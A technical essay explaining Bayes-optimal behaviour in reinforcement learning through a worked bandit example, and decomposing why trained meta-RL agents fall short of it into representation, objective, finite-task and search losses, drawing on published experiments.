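# Why reinforcement learning falls short of Bayes-optimal behaviour even with a good reward function and a representative simulator

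## What Bayes-optimal behaviour is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The agent chooses actions in an environment and, after each one, receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go, steer stratospheric balloons and make robots walk over rough ground, and more recently to adjust large language models after their initial training.

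An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to try some actions to learn which are good, and it gives up reward while doing so. If we specify exactly which environments the agent might be facing and how likely each one is, there is a best way to decide how much to try and when to stop. An agent that acts this way is Bayes-optimal. In theory, enough training with the right reward in a faithful simulator should produce such an agent, but trained agents often fall short.

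### Reinforcement learning in outline

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) explains the basic terms with a racing game. The state is the situation at a given moment: the picture of the track, the speed of the car and the time since the start. The actions are steering, setting the speed and braking. The reward is 1 for reaching the finish and 0 at every other moment. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. One run of the game is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return.

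With those rewards, a slow finish would earn as much as a fast one, so Hoppmann and Scholz discount later rewards by a factor below 1. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the factor can be 1 when an episode has a known, fixed length, in which case every reward counts in full.

A problem is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. If an MDP is small and its probabilities and rewards are known, one can calculate the best policy. Reinforcement learning is for problems where the probabilities are unknown or there are too many states for that calculation.

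During training, the policy, now usually a neural network, plays a batch of episodes. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights based on the rewards, and the adjusted policy plays the next batch. A policy-gradient method uses the recorded episodes to estimate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the expected return. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that raises the expected return, which makes actions that led to unusually high reward more probable.

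Fine-tuning a language model with rewards can be described in the same way, and Murphy covers it in a chapter. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward is a score for the finished answer. The score may come from an automatic check, for example of a sum or a computer program, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

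All this concerns one task at a time. Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains one policy with memory across many tasks so that it learns within each new task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef. Every kitchen is different, with the pots in a different cupboard, and training from scratch in each one would be slow and dangerous. So the makers train the robot in many simulated kitchens before selling it. During this training, an outer loop slowly changes the network's weights over many kitchens. An inner loop then runs in the customer's kitchen, where the robot adapts to what it finds.

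Beck and colleagues describe two standard designs. In one of them, RL², the inner loop doesn't change the network's weights. The policy is a recurrent network, which has an internal memory that it updates at every step. It receives each state together with the previous action and reward, and it keeps its memory from one episode to the next for as long as the task stays the same. The robot can therefore use what it found in the first drawer to decide where to look next. The other design, MAML, adapts by taking policy-gradient steps in the new task, which it can do only after whole episodes.

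### The best policy for an unknown task

In a simple example, an agent makes ten pulls, each time choosing between a safe arm, which always pays 0.5, and an untested arm. There is a 0.3 chance that the untested arm pays 1 on every pull and a 0.7 chance that it pays 0 on every pull. Rewards are not discounted. Such problems are called bandits, after the slot machine, and Murphy lists choosing online advertisements and treatments in clinical trials among their uses.

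The ten-pull game contains two possible tasks, one with a paying arm and one with a dud, and the chances 0.3 and 0.7 are its task distribution. Nobody tells the agent which task it has drawn. All it has to go on is its history, the sequence of observations, actions and rewards up to now. To rate a policy π, average its total reward over the draw of the task M and over any luck within the task:

J(π) = Σ p(M) · E[total reward | task M, policy π], summed over all tasks M

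A Bayes-optimal policy is one whose J(π) is as high as that of any policy that sees only the history.

Bayes-optimality is a property of an agent's behaviour, however the agent computes it. In the ten-pull game, the Bayes-optimal policy will turn out to be "try the unknown arm once, stay if it pays, otherwise go back to the safe one". An agent can follow this rule without calculating any probabilities.

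The definition used here counts reward from the first step. Beck and colleagues also describe a version that ignores reward from some initial episodes and scores the agent only on what it earns afterwards, which changes the best policy. If the first pull's reward in a game didn't count, testing the unknown arm would be right even with only one counted pull to follow. When every pull counts, testing that late is a mistake, as the arithmetic will show.

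### Counting the belief as part of the state

The ten-pull game is not a Markov decision process if the state is only what the agent currently sees. On the fifth pull, the two arms look the same whether or not the agent has already tried the untested one, yet the right action may differ. The right action depends on the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it should assign to the possible tasks given its history. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities by multiplying the starting probability of each task by the chance that the task would have produced the outcomes so far, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the ten-pull game, the belief is a single number b, the probability that the untested arm pays. It starts at 0.3. One pull of the untested arm moves it to 1 or 0, and a pull of the safe arm leaves it unchanged.

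The remedy is to treat the belief as part of the state. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites Martin (1967) and Duff (2002) for this approach. The ordinary state and the belief together form a hyperstate, and the enlarged problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). In Beck and colleagues' definition, the reward for an action is its expected reward under the current belief, and the probability of each next state is an average over the tasks, weighted by the belief. The next belief is computed from the old one and the observed outcome using Bayes' rule.

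In the enlarged problem the agent's ignorance of its task has become ordinary chance, like the roll of a die with known odds. The hyperstate holds everything from the past that matters for the future, so the problem is a proper Markov decision process again, and the standard equation for such processes, the Bellman equation, applies:

V(n, s, b) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′, r | s, a, b) · [r + V(n − 1, s′, b′)]

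Here V(n, s, b) is the most reward the agent can expect from its n remaining steps, starting in state s with belief b. The sum runs over possible next states s′ and rewards r, P is their probability averaged over tasks with weights given by b, and b′ is the belief after observing s′ and r. With no steps left, V is 0. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the same equation with a discount factor and with counts of observed transitions in place of a general belief.

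The terms in square brackets contain the whole trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The immediate reward is r, and V(n − 1, s′, b′) includes any later reward the agent gains by deciding with a better-informed belief. The equation therefore measures the value of information in units of reward and needs no separate curiosity bonus. Information that can't improve the agent's decisions has no value. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that could learn about a kitchen by studying the decorations on its wall, though this would never help it cook.

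We solve the equation backwards, from the last pull to the first. In the ten-pull game the ordinary state never changes, so we can leave it out of the notation. Once the agent is certain, V(n, 1) = n, because a paying arm yields 1 on each pull, and V(n, 0) = 0.5n, because the safe arm is then the better one. At the starting belief of 0.3, the agent has two options.

- The safe arm pays 0.5 and teaches nothing, so its value is 0.5 + V(n − 1, 0.3).
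- The untested arm is worth 0.3 · [1 + (n − 1)] + 0.7 · [0 + 0.5(n − 1)], which simplifies to 0.65n − 0.35.

| Pulls left | Safe arm on every remaining pull | Test now, then keep the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |

Testing the unknown arm lowers the expected total reward when only one or two pulls are left, but raises it when three or more are left, because there is then enough time to benefit if the arm proves better. Making a safe pull first and testing with nine pulls left gives an expected total of 0.5 + 5.5 = 6.0, which is 0.15 less than testing at once. So the Bayes-optimal policy tests the unknown arm on the first pull, keeps whichever arm proves better, and averages a total reward of 6.15.

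"Optimal" is relative to the task distribution. If the chance of a paying arm were p instead of 0.3, testing at the start of a ten-pull game would yield an expected 10p + 4.5(1 − p), which exceeds 5 only when p is above 1/11, about 0.09. Below that, the Bayes-optimal policy never tries the unknown arm, and this is not an error even in a game where the arm would have paid 1 every time. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) likewise describes the best actions in a BAMDP as best for an agent with a particular starting belief.

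The ten-pull game also shows why a correct belief is not enough. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) describes a common shortcut that holds the belief fixed while the agent plans and updates it only as new observations arrive. In this game, an agent using the shortcut never tries the untested arm. At a belief of 0.3, it values that arm at 0.3 for every future pull and the safe arm at 0.5, so it keeps pulling the safe arm and never gets an observation that could change the comparison. It ends up with 5.0, even though its belief is correct throughout. The shortcut leaves out how the belief will change and lead to better decisions. Ma and Lee's own algorithm compensates by mixing a reward for uncertainty into the plan.

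The example with ten pulls and two all-or-nothing tasks is unusually simple. In most bandits, one pull reveals very little about the task. If each arm gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability, the belief in Murphy's version consists of a count of successes and a count of failures for each arm, and the estimated probabilities change slightly after every pull. Games with changing states are harder still. The number of reachable hyperstates can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so exact solutions are available only for small problems.

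### Four reference values

Four ways of playing the ten-pull game give four different averages. The middle columns show the expected total in each kind of game.

| Way of playing | Untested arm pays 1 (chance 0.3) | Untested arm pays 0 (chance 0.7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed optimum | 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 10 | 4.5 | 6.15 |
| Posterior sampling | 8.87 | 4.51 | 5.82 |
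| Best policy that ignores its history | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The informed optimum is the expected reward of an agent that is told at the start which task it faces. This agent goes straight to the right arm and averages 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 5 = 6.5. The Bayes-optimal policy averages 0.35 less, because it loses half a point in the 70 per cent of games where the test reveals a dud. No agent that starts without the information can close this gap, because it must either run the test or act without knowing which task it faces. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note more generally that a Bayes-optimal policy can earn less than the optimum for a known task, since it may need extra actions to find out what the task is.

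The sensible measure of a trained policy is its Bayes gap, the expected reward of the Bayes-optimal policy minus that of the trained one. In the ten-pull game, the Bayes-optimal policy averages 6.15 and the informed optimum is 6.5, so a policy that averages 6.0 has a Bayes gap of 0.15, although it is 0.5 below the informed optimum. Much of the literature measures regret instead. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define a bandit player's regret as the total reward it would have earned from the best arm minus what it did earn, and Ma and Lee likewise compare with the optimum for the true task. By that measure, even Bayes-optimal play in the ten-pull game has an expected regret of 0.35. Regret is useful, particularly because the Bayes-optimal value is often impossible to calculate, but a positive regret does not by itself show that a policy could have done better with what it had seen.

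Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is the best-known alternative to full planning over beliefs. The agent draws one task at random from its current belief, acts as if that task were the true one, updates its belief, and repeats. In the ten-pull game the belief stays at 0.3 until the agent first tries the unknown arm, so on each pull before then it tries that arm with probability 0.3. If the arm is good, the agent makes on average 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.27, safe pulls before trying it. Each safe pull forgoes half a point, so the average total is 8.87. If the arm is a dud, the agent loses half a point by testing it, except in the 3 per cent of games in which it never does, and the average total is 4.51. The average over both cases, weighted by their probabilities, is 5.82, a Bayes gap of 0.33.

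The loss arises because an agent that always acts as if it knew its task never does anything in order to find out what the task is. It tests only by chance, when the task it draws happens to favour that action. An agent that drew one task at the start and kept it for all ten pulls would average 4.4 points, which is worse than never testing. If the agent redraws on every pull, its total loss in this game stays a little over a third of a point however long the game lasts, which is negligible over a thousand pulls.

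The waste can be easier to see in larger problems. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) placed an agent in a corner of a grid with a goal somewhere in a marked area, and gave it six episodes of 15 steps, each starting from the same corner. The Bayes-optimal policy searches the possible squares in turn until it reaches the goal. Posterior sampling picks a possible square, takes the shortest route there, and picks another if the goal isn't there. It often crosses squares it has already searched. Averaged over all goal positions, the Bayes-optimal policy performed as well as a policy that knew the goal's position from the second episode on, whereas posterior sampling took until the sixth. Posterior sampling is appealing because planning for one sampled task at a time takes far less computation than planning over beliefs. Some training methods aim for it instead of the Bayes-optimal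 policy.

The lowest value in the table, 5.0, is the most that any policy can average if it ignores its history. Such a policy can choose randomly or according to the time step, but each pull still earns 0.5 from the safe arm or an average of 0.3 from the untested one, so ten pulls average at most 5 in total. The Bayes-optimal policy scores 1.15 points more because it uses the results of earlier pulls to choose later ones.

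Bayes-optimal play is best on average over the task distribution, but a much cruder policy can beat it on a particular task. The middle columns show that when the untested arm is a dud, the policy that never tests gets 5 and the Bayes-optimal policy gets only 4.5. This happens in seven games out of ten, so testing will usually look like a mistake.

### What the two assumptions grant

If we assume that the reward function is good and the simulator is representative, we can set aside two familiar explanations for why trained agents fall short of Bayes-optimal behaviour.

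A reward function is good if its total over an episode is what the designer wants the agent to maximise. In the ten-pull game, that total is the sum of the payouts. Assuming a good reward function rules out cases where an agent scores highly in ways its designers didn't intend. The reward can still be infrequent and hard to learn from. For example, a robot chef rewarded only for a finished meal gets nothing for opening the right cupboard. The training algorithm may also maximise a somewhat different quantity from the total reward.

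A representative simulator reproduces each task accurately, so that any action has the same consequences as in use, and draws tasks with the same frequencies as in use. The frequencies matter as much as the accuracy. If a simulator of the ten-pull game modelled every arm's behaviour correctly but had the untested arm pay in only one game out of twenty, the best policy in that simulator would never test the arm, and it would earn 5.0 instead of 6.15 in the real game.

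Together, the assumptions guarantee that each policy's expected reward in the simulator equals its expected reward in use, as measured by what the designer cares about. The Bayes-optimal policy for the simulator is therefore also Bayes-optimal for the world, and any Bayes gap in a trained policy must come from the training or the policy itself.

A good reward function and a representative simulator guarantee nothing else. They don't provide a formula for the task distribution, and Beck and colleagues note that meta-RL methods work from samples of it. A training run draws a finite number of tasks, and that sample can differ from the distribution however faithful the simulator is. Computation is also limited, and the policy has only the memory and time per action that its designers gave it. Training can also fail. A policy worth 6.15 exists, and the simulator would score it at 6.15 if training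 produced it, but the training algorithm still has to find it, usually starting from a network with random weights.

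## Why training in a faithful simulator should produce it

We found the Bayes-optimal policy for the ten-pull game by solving an equation backwards. Training doesn't solve that equation or require anyone to write down a belief. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training should still produce Bayes-optimal behaviour.

### From average reward to Bayes-optimal play

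A policy's expected reward J(π) is an average over the task distribution, and a simulator can estimate it. Let the simulator draw N tasks, play the policy once in each, and average the totals:

Ĵ(π) = (1/N) · Σ (total reward in game n), summed over N games with tasks drawn from p(M)

As N grows, the estimate approaches J(π). In the ten-pull game, the policy that tests first and keeps the better arm totals 10 in 30 per cent of games and 4.5 in the rest, so its total has a standard deviation of about 2.5. An average over 100 games is therefore typically off by about 0.25, and over 10,000 games by about 0.025. Ortega and colleagues write the same estimate in terms of a loss to minimise, which for an agent is the negative reward.

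The score depends only on what happens in each game, and the network never receives the identity of the task. Its memory also starts in the same state in every game, so it has to use what has happened so far in that game to play differently when the untested arm pays than when it doesn't. The memory only has to hold a summary of that history that keeps everything relevant to later decisions, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic. In the ten-pull game, three memory states are enough: not yet tested, tested and paid, and tested and failed.

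Beck and colleagues note, from the theory of partially observable problems, that the belief is one such summary. In these problems part of the state is hidden from the agent, and here the hidden part is which task it faces.

The network learns the belief from the frequencies in the training games. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator that draws a coin's bias afresh for each sequence of tosses. If every bias is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, which is 3/4 after two heads in two tosses. Among the simulated sequences that open with two heads, three-quarters have heads on the next toss, because coins that favour heads produce that opening more often. A network that makes the best average predictions over those sequences will therefore predict 3/4, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. Ortega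 and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and found that its memory states, when plotted, formed a lattice closely resembling that of a program that counts heads and tails.

Acting is harder to learn than predicting, because the histories a network is trained on depend on its own actions. A network that never pulls the untested arm gets no data on what to do after that arm gives a reward. In the procedure that Ortega and colleagues describe, the network estimates the total future reward of each action given its history. It chooses actions almost at random at first, then increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. The early random choices give it time to learn the value of actions that look poor early on.

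Suppose training ends with the policy with the highest average reward over a very large sample of tasks, and the network could have represented any policy that depends on the history. Then no history-dependent policy has a noticeably higher J(π), which is what Bayes-optimal means. Since this last step is true by definition, if the trained policy falls short of Bayes-optimal, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

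### What the argument takes for granted

The network must be able to represent a Bayes-optimal policy. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, restate the argument for psychologists and consider this requirement fairly harmless, since a wide enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. But that result puts no limit on the network's size. Ortega and colleagues point out that the number of distinct responses a network must learn can grow exponentially with episode length. That number stays small only when many histories call for the same response, as with the coin, where the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

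The algorithm also has to maximise expected reward, because a different target can change the result even with the same simulator, tasks and memory. Ortega and colleagues also describe training a network to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task. In the ten-pull game, such an expert goes to the untested arm in 30 per cent of games. The network's input doesn't show which games those are, so it learns to pull that arm with probability 0.3 until it has tried it. This is posterior sampling, which averages 5.82 instead of 6.15.

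A training run must sample enough tasks that the average over them ranks policies in the same order as J(π). Ortega and colleagues warn that this average converges slowly, which is one reason meta-learning can take a great deal of compute.

Finally, training has to find the best policy. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", and say that whether it holds depends on the shape of the loss surface, the optimiser and the network's memory, among other things. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees it. They rely instead on the observation that networks trained this way often come very close to Bayesian inference.

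### A test on problems with known answers

Much of that evidence comes from *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), which uses 14 task distributions simple enough for a Bayesian solution to serve as a benchmark. In ten of them, the agent predicts the next observation in a sequence, such as a coin toss or a draw from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four are two-armed bandits in which both arms are uncertain. Two of the bandits give rewards of 0 or 1 with unknown probabilities, and two give rewards that vary around an unknown mean. Every episode lasts 20 steps.

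The agents were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, with layers of 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten agents on each task distribution, each from different random starting weights. Training lasted 10 million steps for prediction and 100 million for bandits. The bandit agents learned by a policy-gradient method from rewards discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, with a small bonus for keeping their choices random.

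To compare predictions, Mikulik and colleagues fed the same observations to a trained network and to the Bayesian predictor. At each step they measured how far apart their probabilities were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the probabilities are identical. They summed the divergence over each episode and averaged the totals over 500 episodes. For bandits, they used the absolute difference in average reward between the trained agent and the Bayes-optimal one. Comparing the agents' choices would be misleading, because two optimal agents may choose differently when the arms are equally good.

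By these measures the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian agents. Mikulik and colleagues also found that the ten runs on each task behaved differently early in training, then all approached the Bayesian solution in much the same way. The networks learned some steps within an episode sooner than others.

Similar behaviour could come from different computations, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the memories of the trained network and the Bayesian agent. They gave both agents the same history and trained a small extra network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. They then ran the second agent from the translated memory and checked whether it acted as the first would have. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but in the opposite direction the outputs did not always match.

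Mikulik and colleagues think the trained networks store more information than they need. The Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads–tails–heads as after tails–heads–heads, because both contain two heads and one tail. A trained network may have a different state for each sequence. Either state can be translated into the count, but the count isn't enough to recover which state the network was in. The extra detail doesn't reduce reward as long as the network responds to both states in the same way, and the training objective doesn't discourage it.

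The memory comparison is weaker evidence than the behavioural one. In the bandit tasks, even the memories of untrained networks could be translated fairly accurately, probably because a large random network tends to give every history its own memory state. A good match between memories therefore isn't enough to show that training produced it; the outputs have to match as well.

Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases "when optimal policies are in the search space, and training converges to those policies". They add that one or both conditions may fail in more complex problems. In their experiments, agents that saw only a short window of recent steps performed far worse. The study confirms that the argument's conclusion holds when its premises do, and that ordinary networks and training methods can satisfy those premises on small problems.

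### Whether the bandit benchmark is exact

The benchmark is exact for the ten prediction tasks, because simple formulas give the Bayesian predictions. For the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues write down the correct backward equation for 20 steps but say that computing it directly is intractable, so they use Gittins indices instead.

A Gittins index is the highest price per pull that an agent should be willing to pay to play an arm, given that it can stop whenever it likes. The strategy is to calculate the index of each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest one. In the ten-pull game, an agent that pays a price g per pull with n pulls left would keep the untested arm if it pays and give up after one pull if it doesn't. It breaks even when 0.3 · n(1 − g) = 0.7 · g, so the index is:

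g = 0.3n / (0.3n + 0.7)

The risky arm's index is 0.81 with ten pulls left, 0.56 with three, 0.46 with two and 0.30 with one. The safe arm's index is always 0.5, so the strategy is to test the risky arm when at least three pulls remain, as the Bellman equation requires.

The match is exact because only one of the arms is uncertain. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains that when several arms are uncertain, the index strategy is Bayes-optimal in general only if play never ends and each reward is given a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. When the number of pulls is fixed, the strategy can be suboptimal. The bandits in Mikulik and colleagues' study have two uncertain arms and stop after 20 pulls, so neither version of the index is guaranteed to give the exact optimum.

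The size of the error depends on which version of the index the agent uses. An index for endless play ignores the approaching end. With a discount of 0.95, the untested arm's index would be about 0.90 on every pull. An agent that hadn't yet tested that arm would therefore do so even on the last pull, for an expected 0.3 instead of a certain 0.5. About 36 per cent of the total weight in endless play at that discount falls after the twentieth pull. An index that accounts for the remaining pulls should do better. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) compares this index with the exact optimum in a two-armed bandit paying 0 or 1, for games of up to 70 pulls, and uses the results to support it as an approximation. Lattimore also supports its use with two arms.

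An exact benchmark was available for half of the bandit tasks. When arms pay 0 or 1, the belief depends only on the number of successes and failures of each arm, and 20 pulls allow just 10,626 combinations of these four counts. A computer can solve the backward equation over all of them in moments if it stores each value instead of recalculating it for every history.

I don't expect the correction to change the overall picture, but it affects what the bandit figures mean. The true optimum may be slightly above the benchmark, and a trained network could beat the benchmark. The measure would count that as an error because it ignores the sign of the difference. The bandit results show that the networks earned about as much as a strong strategy, which is a slightly weaker result than a Bayes gap of zero.

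### Almost optimal search in a grid

Bandits have no changing state, so the grid world of Zintgraf and colleagues is a useful second test. The grid has 25 squares, and the agent loses 0.1 for each step it spends off the hidden goal and earns 1 for each step on it. The benchmark is the Bayes-optimal search, which matches the informed policy from the second episode onward.

Zintgraf and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, RL² and their own variBAD, to collect as much reward as possible over four episodes. RL² is the plain recurrent design, while variBAD trains the belief separately. One part of variBAD turns the history into a probability distribution over five numbers that stand for the task. During training, another part predicts past and future rewards from those numbers, including rewards in squares the agent hasn't visited yet. The policy receives this approximate belief along with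 the current state.

Both designs came close to the Bayes-optimal return on average over 20 training runs each, and variBAD matched the informed policy from the third episode. But Zintgraf and colleagues found the exact Bayes-optimal solution in only four of the 20 variBAD runs and in none of the RL² runs. The best plan leaves squares for the second episode that all lie along one shortest path from the start, so that the agent can check them in a single trip. The agents from the other runs left squares that didn't all lie along one such path.

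Near-optimal average reward is much easier to reach than optimal behaviour. Even on a 25-square grid, with a perfect simulator and the right reward, 36 of 40 training runs ended with a policy that earns very slightly less reward than the best one.

Zintgraf and colleagues also trained variBAD on simulated walking and running robots, where nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy. They compared variBAD with a trained policy that receives a description of the task, and variBAD did almost as well in the first episode. In later episodes, another method slightly outperformed the comparison policy. No method can do better on average than an optimal policy that is told the task, so the comparison policy was not optimal. The evidence for Bayes-optimal behaviour is therefore much less direct in problems of this size.

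### Splitting the Bayes gap into four losses

Each premise of the argument can fail separately, and we can measure each failure in units of reward. To do so, we place three intermediate policies between the Bayes-optimal policy π* and the trained policy π_trained:

- π_class has the highest expected reward of all the policies that the network can represent.
- π_objective is the policy in that class with the highest score on the objective that the algorithm maximises, averaged over the full task distribution.
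- π_tasks is the policy in that class with the highest score on the same objective, averaged over the tasks that training actually drew.

If several policies tie for the highest score, we take the one with the highest expected reward. The Bayes gap is then the sum of four differences, because the intermediate terms cancel:

J(π*) − J(π_trained) = [J(π*) − J(π_class)] + [J(π_class) − J(π_objective)] + [J(π_objective) − J(π_tasks)] + [J(π_tasks) − J(π_trained)]

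From left to right, the brackets are the representation loss, the objective loss, the finite-task loss and the search loss. All four are measured in true expected reward J, whatever the training algorithm maximises.

The representation loss can't be negative, because π* is the best of all policies that see only the history, and π_class is one of those. The objective loss can't be negative either, because π_class has the highest expected reward of all policies that the network can represent, and π_objective is one of them.

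The finite-task loss can be negative if the objective differs from expected reward. Suppose the algorithm in the ten-pull game halves the weight of each successive reward. Later pulls then count for so little that testing the unknown arm is worthwhile only if the chance that it pays exceeds about 0.33. The real chance is 0.3, so π_objective never tests and earns 5.0. But suppose the training run draws only ten tasks and four of them happen to have a paying arm. About 35 per cent of runs would draw at least four. The chance in this sample is 0.4, so π_tasks tests at once and earns 6.15. The finite-task loss is then −1.15, which cancels the objective loss. If the objective is expected reward itself, the finite-task loss can't be negative, because π_objective is already the best policy in the class.

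The search loss can be negative even with the right objective, because π_tasks is the best policy for the sample, not the full distribution. Suppose a run draws 20 tasks and only one has a paying arm, which is very unlikely but keeps the arithmetic simple. The best policy for that sample never tests and earns 5.0. If training stops early, while the network still tests on the first pull half the time and otherwise plays safe, the network earns more on the full distribution than it would after thorough training, 0.5 · 6.15 + 0.5 · 5.0 = 5.575.

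| Training of the ten-pull game | Representation | Objective | Finite-task | Search | Bayes gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without memory | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Network imitates an expert who knows the task | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Each reward counts half as much as the last; 4 of 10 sampled arms pay | 0 | 1.15 | −1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 20 sampled arms pays; training stops early | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | −0.575 | 0.575 |

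The split depends partly on the order of the intermediate policies. If we had introduced the ten sampled tasks before the discounted objective in the table's third row, both losses would have been zero, because the best policy for that sample tests immediately with or without the discount. The total is the same in either order, but a loss of 1.15 from the objective doesn't mean that correcting the objective would always gain 1.15.

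In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet use a similar decomposition for supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers. Approximation error comes from the limits of the family of functions the program can choose from, and corresponds to the representation loss. Estimation error comes from the finite number of examples, like the finite-task loss, and optimisation error comes from incomplete minimisation, like the search loss. Their decomposition has no counterpart to the objective loss, because the program minimises the same kind of error that they use to judge it. For that reason the estimation error can't be negative, although the optimisation error can.

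Their analysis also shows why reducing one of these losses alone can be a mistake. A larger family of functions lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. When computing time is the main limit, a rough method that processes more examples can reach a lower total error than a precise method that processes fewer. Training in a simulator often resembles this case, because the simulator can keep producing new tasks as long as there is time to play them.

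The comparison is less helpful for the search loss. When Bottou and Bousquet calculate how quickly different algorithms reduce the optimisation error, they assume a convex problem, one with a single minimum that small downhill steps will eventually reach. Training a recurrent network on games that it plays itself has no such guarantee, so the search loss can remain large however long training continues.

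## Limits on what the policy can remember and compute

The representation loss is the part of the Bayes gap that remains even if training finds the best policy the network can represent. It can arise because the network has too little memory to keep what matters in the history, or because it can do too little computation before each action to use what it remembers.

A small change to the ten-pull game separates the limit on computation from the limit on memory. Suppose a long number stays on the screen throughout, and the untested arm gives a reward only if the number's smallest prime factor has a certain property, which holds in 30 per cent of games. The number determines which task it is, so the correct belief is 1 or 0 from the start and the Bayes-optimal policy averages 6.5. An agent that can't factor the number in time has to test the arm instead, and averages 6.15. This agent has forgotten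 nothing, so its loss of 0.35 comes entirely from limited computation. In the original game, a network without memory loses 1.15, and a faster processor would not reduce that loss.

### How much an agent needs to remember

Two memory states are enough for optimal play of the original game, because two of the three states described earlier, "not yet tested" and "tested and paid", call for the same action. The agent starts in a state where it pulls the untested arm. If that arm pays 0, the agent moves to the other state and pulls the safe arm from then on. A policy with only one state can't use its history, so adding one bit of memory gains the full 1.15 points.

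One bit of memory helps less when payouts are random. Suppose each of two arms pays 1 with an unknown probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An obvious two-state rule is to repeat an arm after a payout and switch after a failure. Over a long game, an agent following this rule averages about 0.59 per pull. An agent that remembers everything approaches 0.67, and one that ignores its history gets 0.5. The two-state agent keeps abandoning the better arm because it can't distinguish an unlucky pull from a bad arm.

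Optimal play in such a game still takes little memory, because it depends only on how many times each arm has paid and not paid. Each pull has four possible results (two arms, each paying or not), so 20 pulls can produce about 1.1 trillion different histories. But the four counts must add up to 20, so only 23 · 22 · 21 / 6 = 1,771 combinations of counts are possible. Eleven bits can store any of them, and 28 bits are enough after 1,000 pulls.

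Other problems require the policy to remember far more. For example, an agent might have four actions on a grid of 25 squares and no prior knowledge of where they lead. To learn this, it may need to keep 2,500 counts, one for every combination of square, action and next square.

The short-window agents that did badly in the study by Mikulik and colleagues had no internal memory and saw only a fixed number of recent steps. Over 20 repetitions, a window as long as the episode recovered almost all of the lost performance in some prediction tasks. In other tasks, performance levelled off below the recurrent network's as the window grew.

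A window that covers the whole episode contains the full history, so missing information can't explain any remaining shortfall. From this experiment, we can't tell whether the network is unable to compute the right response from a raw list of steps or whether training failed to find the weights that would let it do so.

### How much context a transformer needs

Many recent agents use a transformer, a network that reads a stretch of the agent's history, called the context, all at once. A longer context takes more memory and computing time, so it helps to know how much is necessary. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) answers this exactly for one part of the problem, estimating how much reward a fixed policy will earn from each state.

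The method they consider is temporal-difference learning. From a record of past steps, the agent estimates the average reward r in each state and the matrix P of probabilities of moving from one state to another. It starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies

v_new = r + γ · P · v_old

where γ is the discount factor. The first round gives r. The second adds γPr, the third adds γ²P²r, and so on. Each round therefore adds one more list of numbers, with one entry per state.

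Some of these lists may be combinations of earlier ones. For example, if every state has the same average reward, each new list is a scaled-down copy of the first, so the first list is enough to reconstruct the rest. The number of independent lists among the first L is called the Krylov dimension. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is the smallest number of context tokens from which a fixed linear rule can reproduce all L rounds exactly. The Krylov dimension can't exceed the number of states or the number of rounds, however long the original record was.

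With fewer tokens than that, some error is unavoidable. Relative to the size of the rewards, the smallest worst-case error with m tokens is of the order of

γ^m · max{1, 1/(m(1 − γ))}

and the proven bounds are 1/64 and about 7.4 times this expression. At γ = 0.99 the expression is about 9 for 10 tokens, 4.1 for 20, 0.37 for 100 and 0.007 for 500. The early improvement is slow: up to about 100 tokens, which is 1/(1 − γ), doubling the context does little better than halve the error. Beyond that the error shrinks geometrically.

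These are worst cases, and a real task can be easier. In mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill, exact reproduction would need the largest possible context for its 452 features, but a context of dimension 32 reduced the error to about 0.01.

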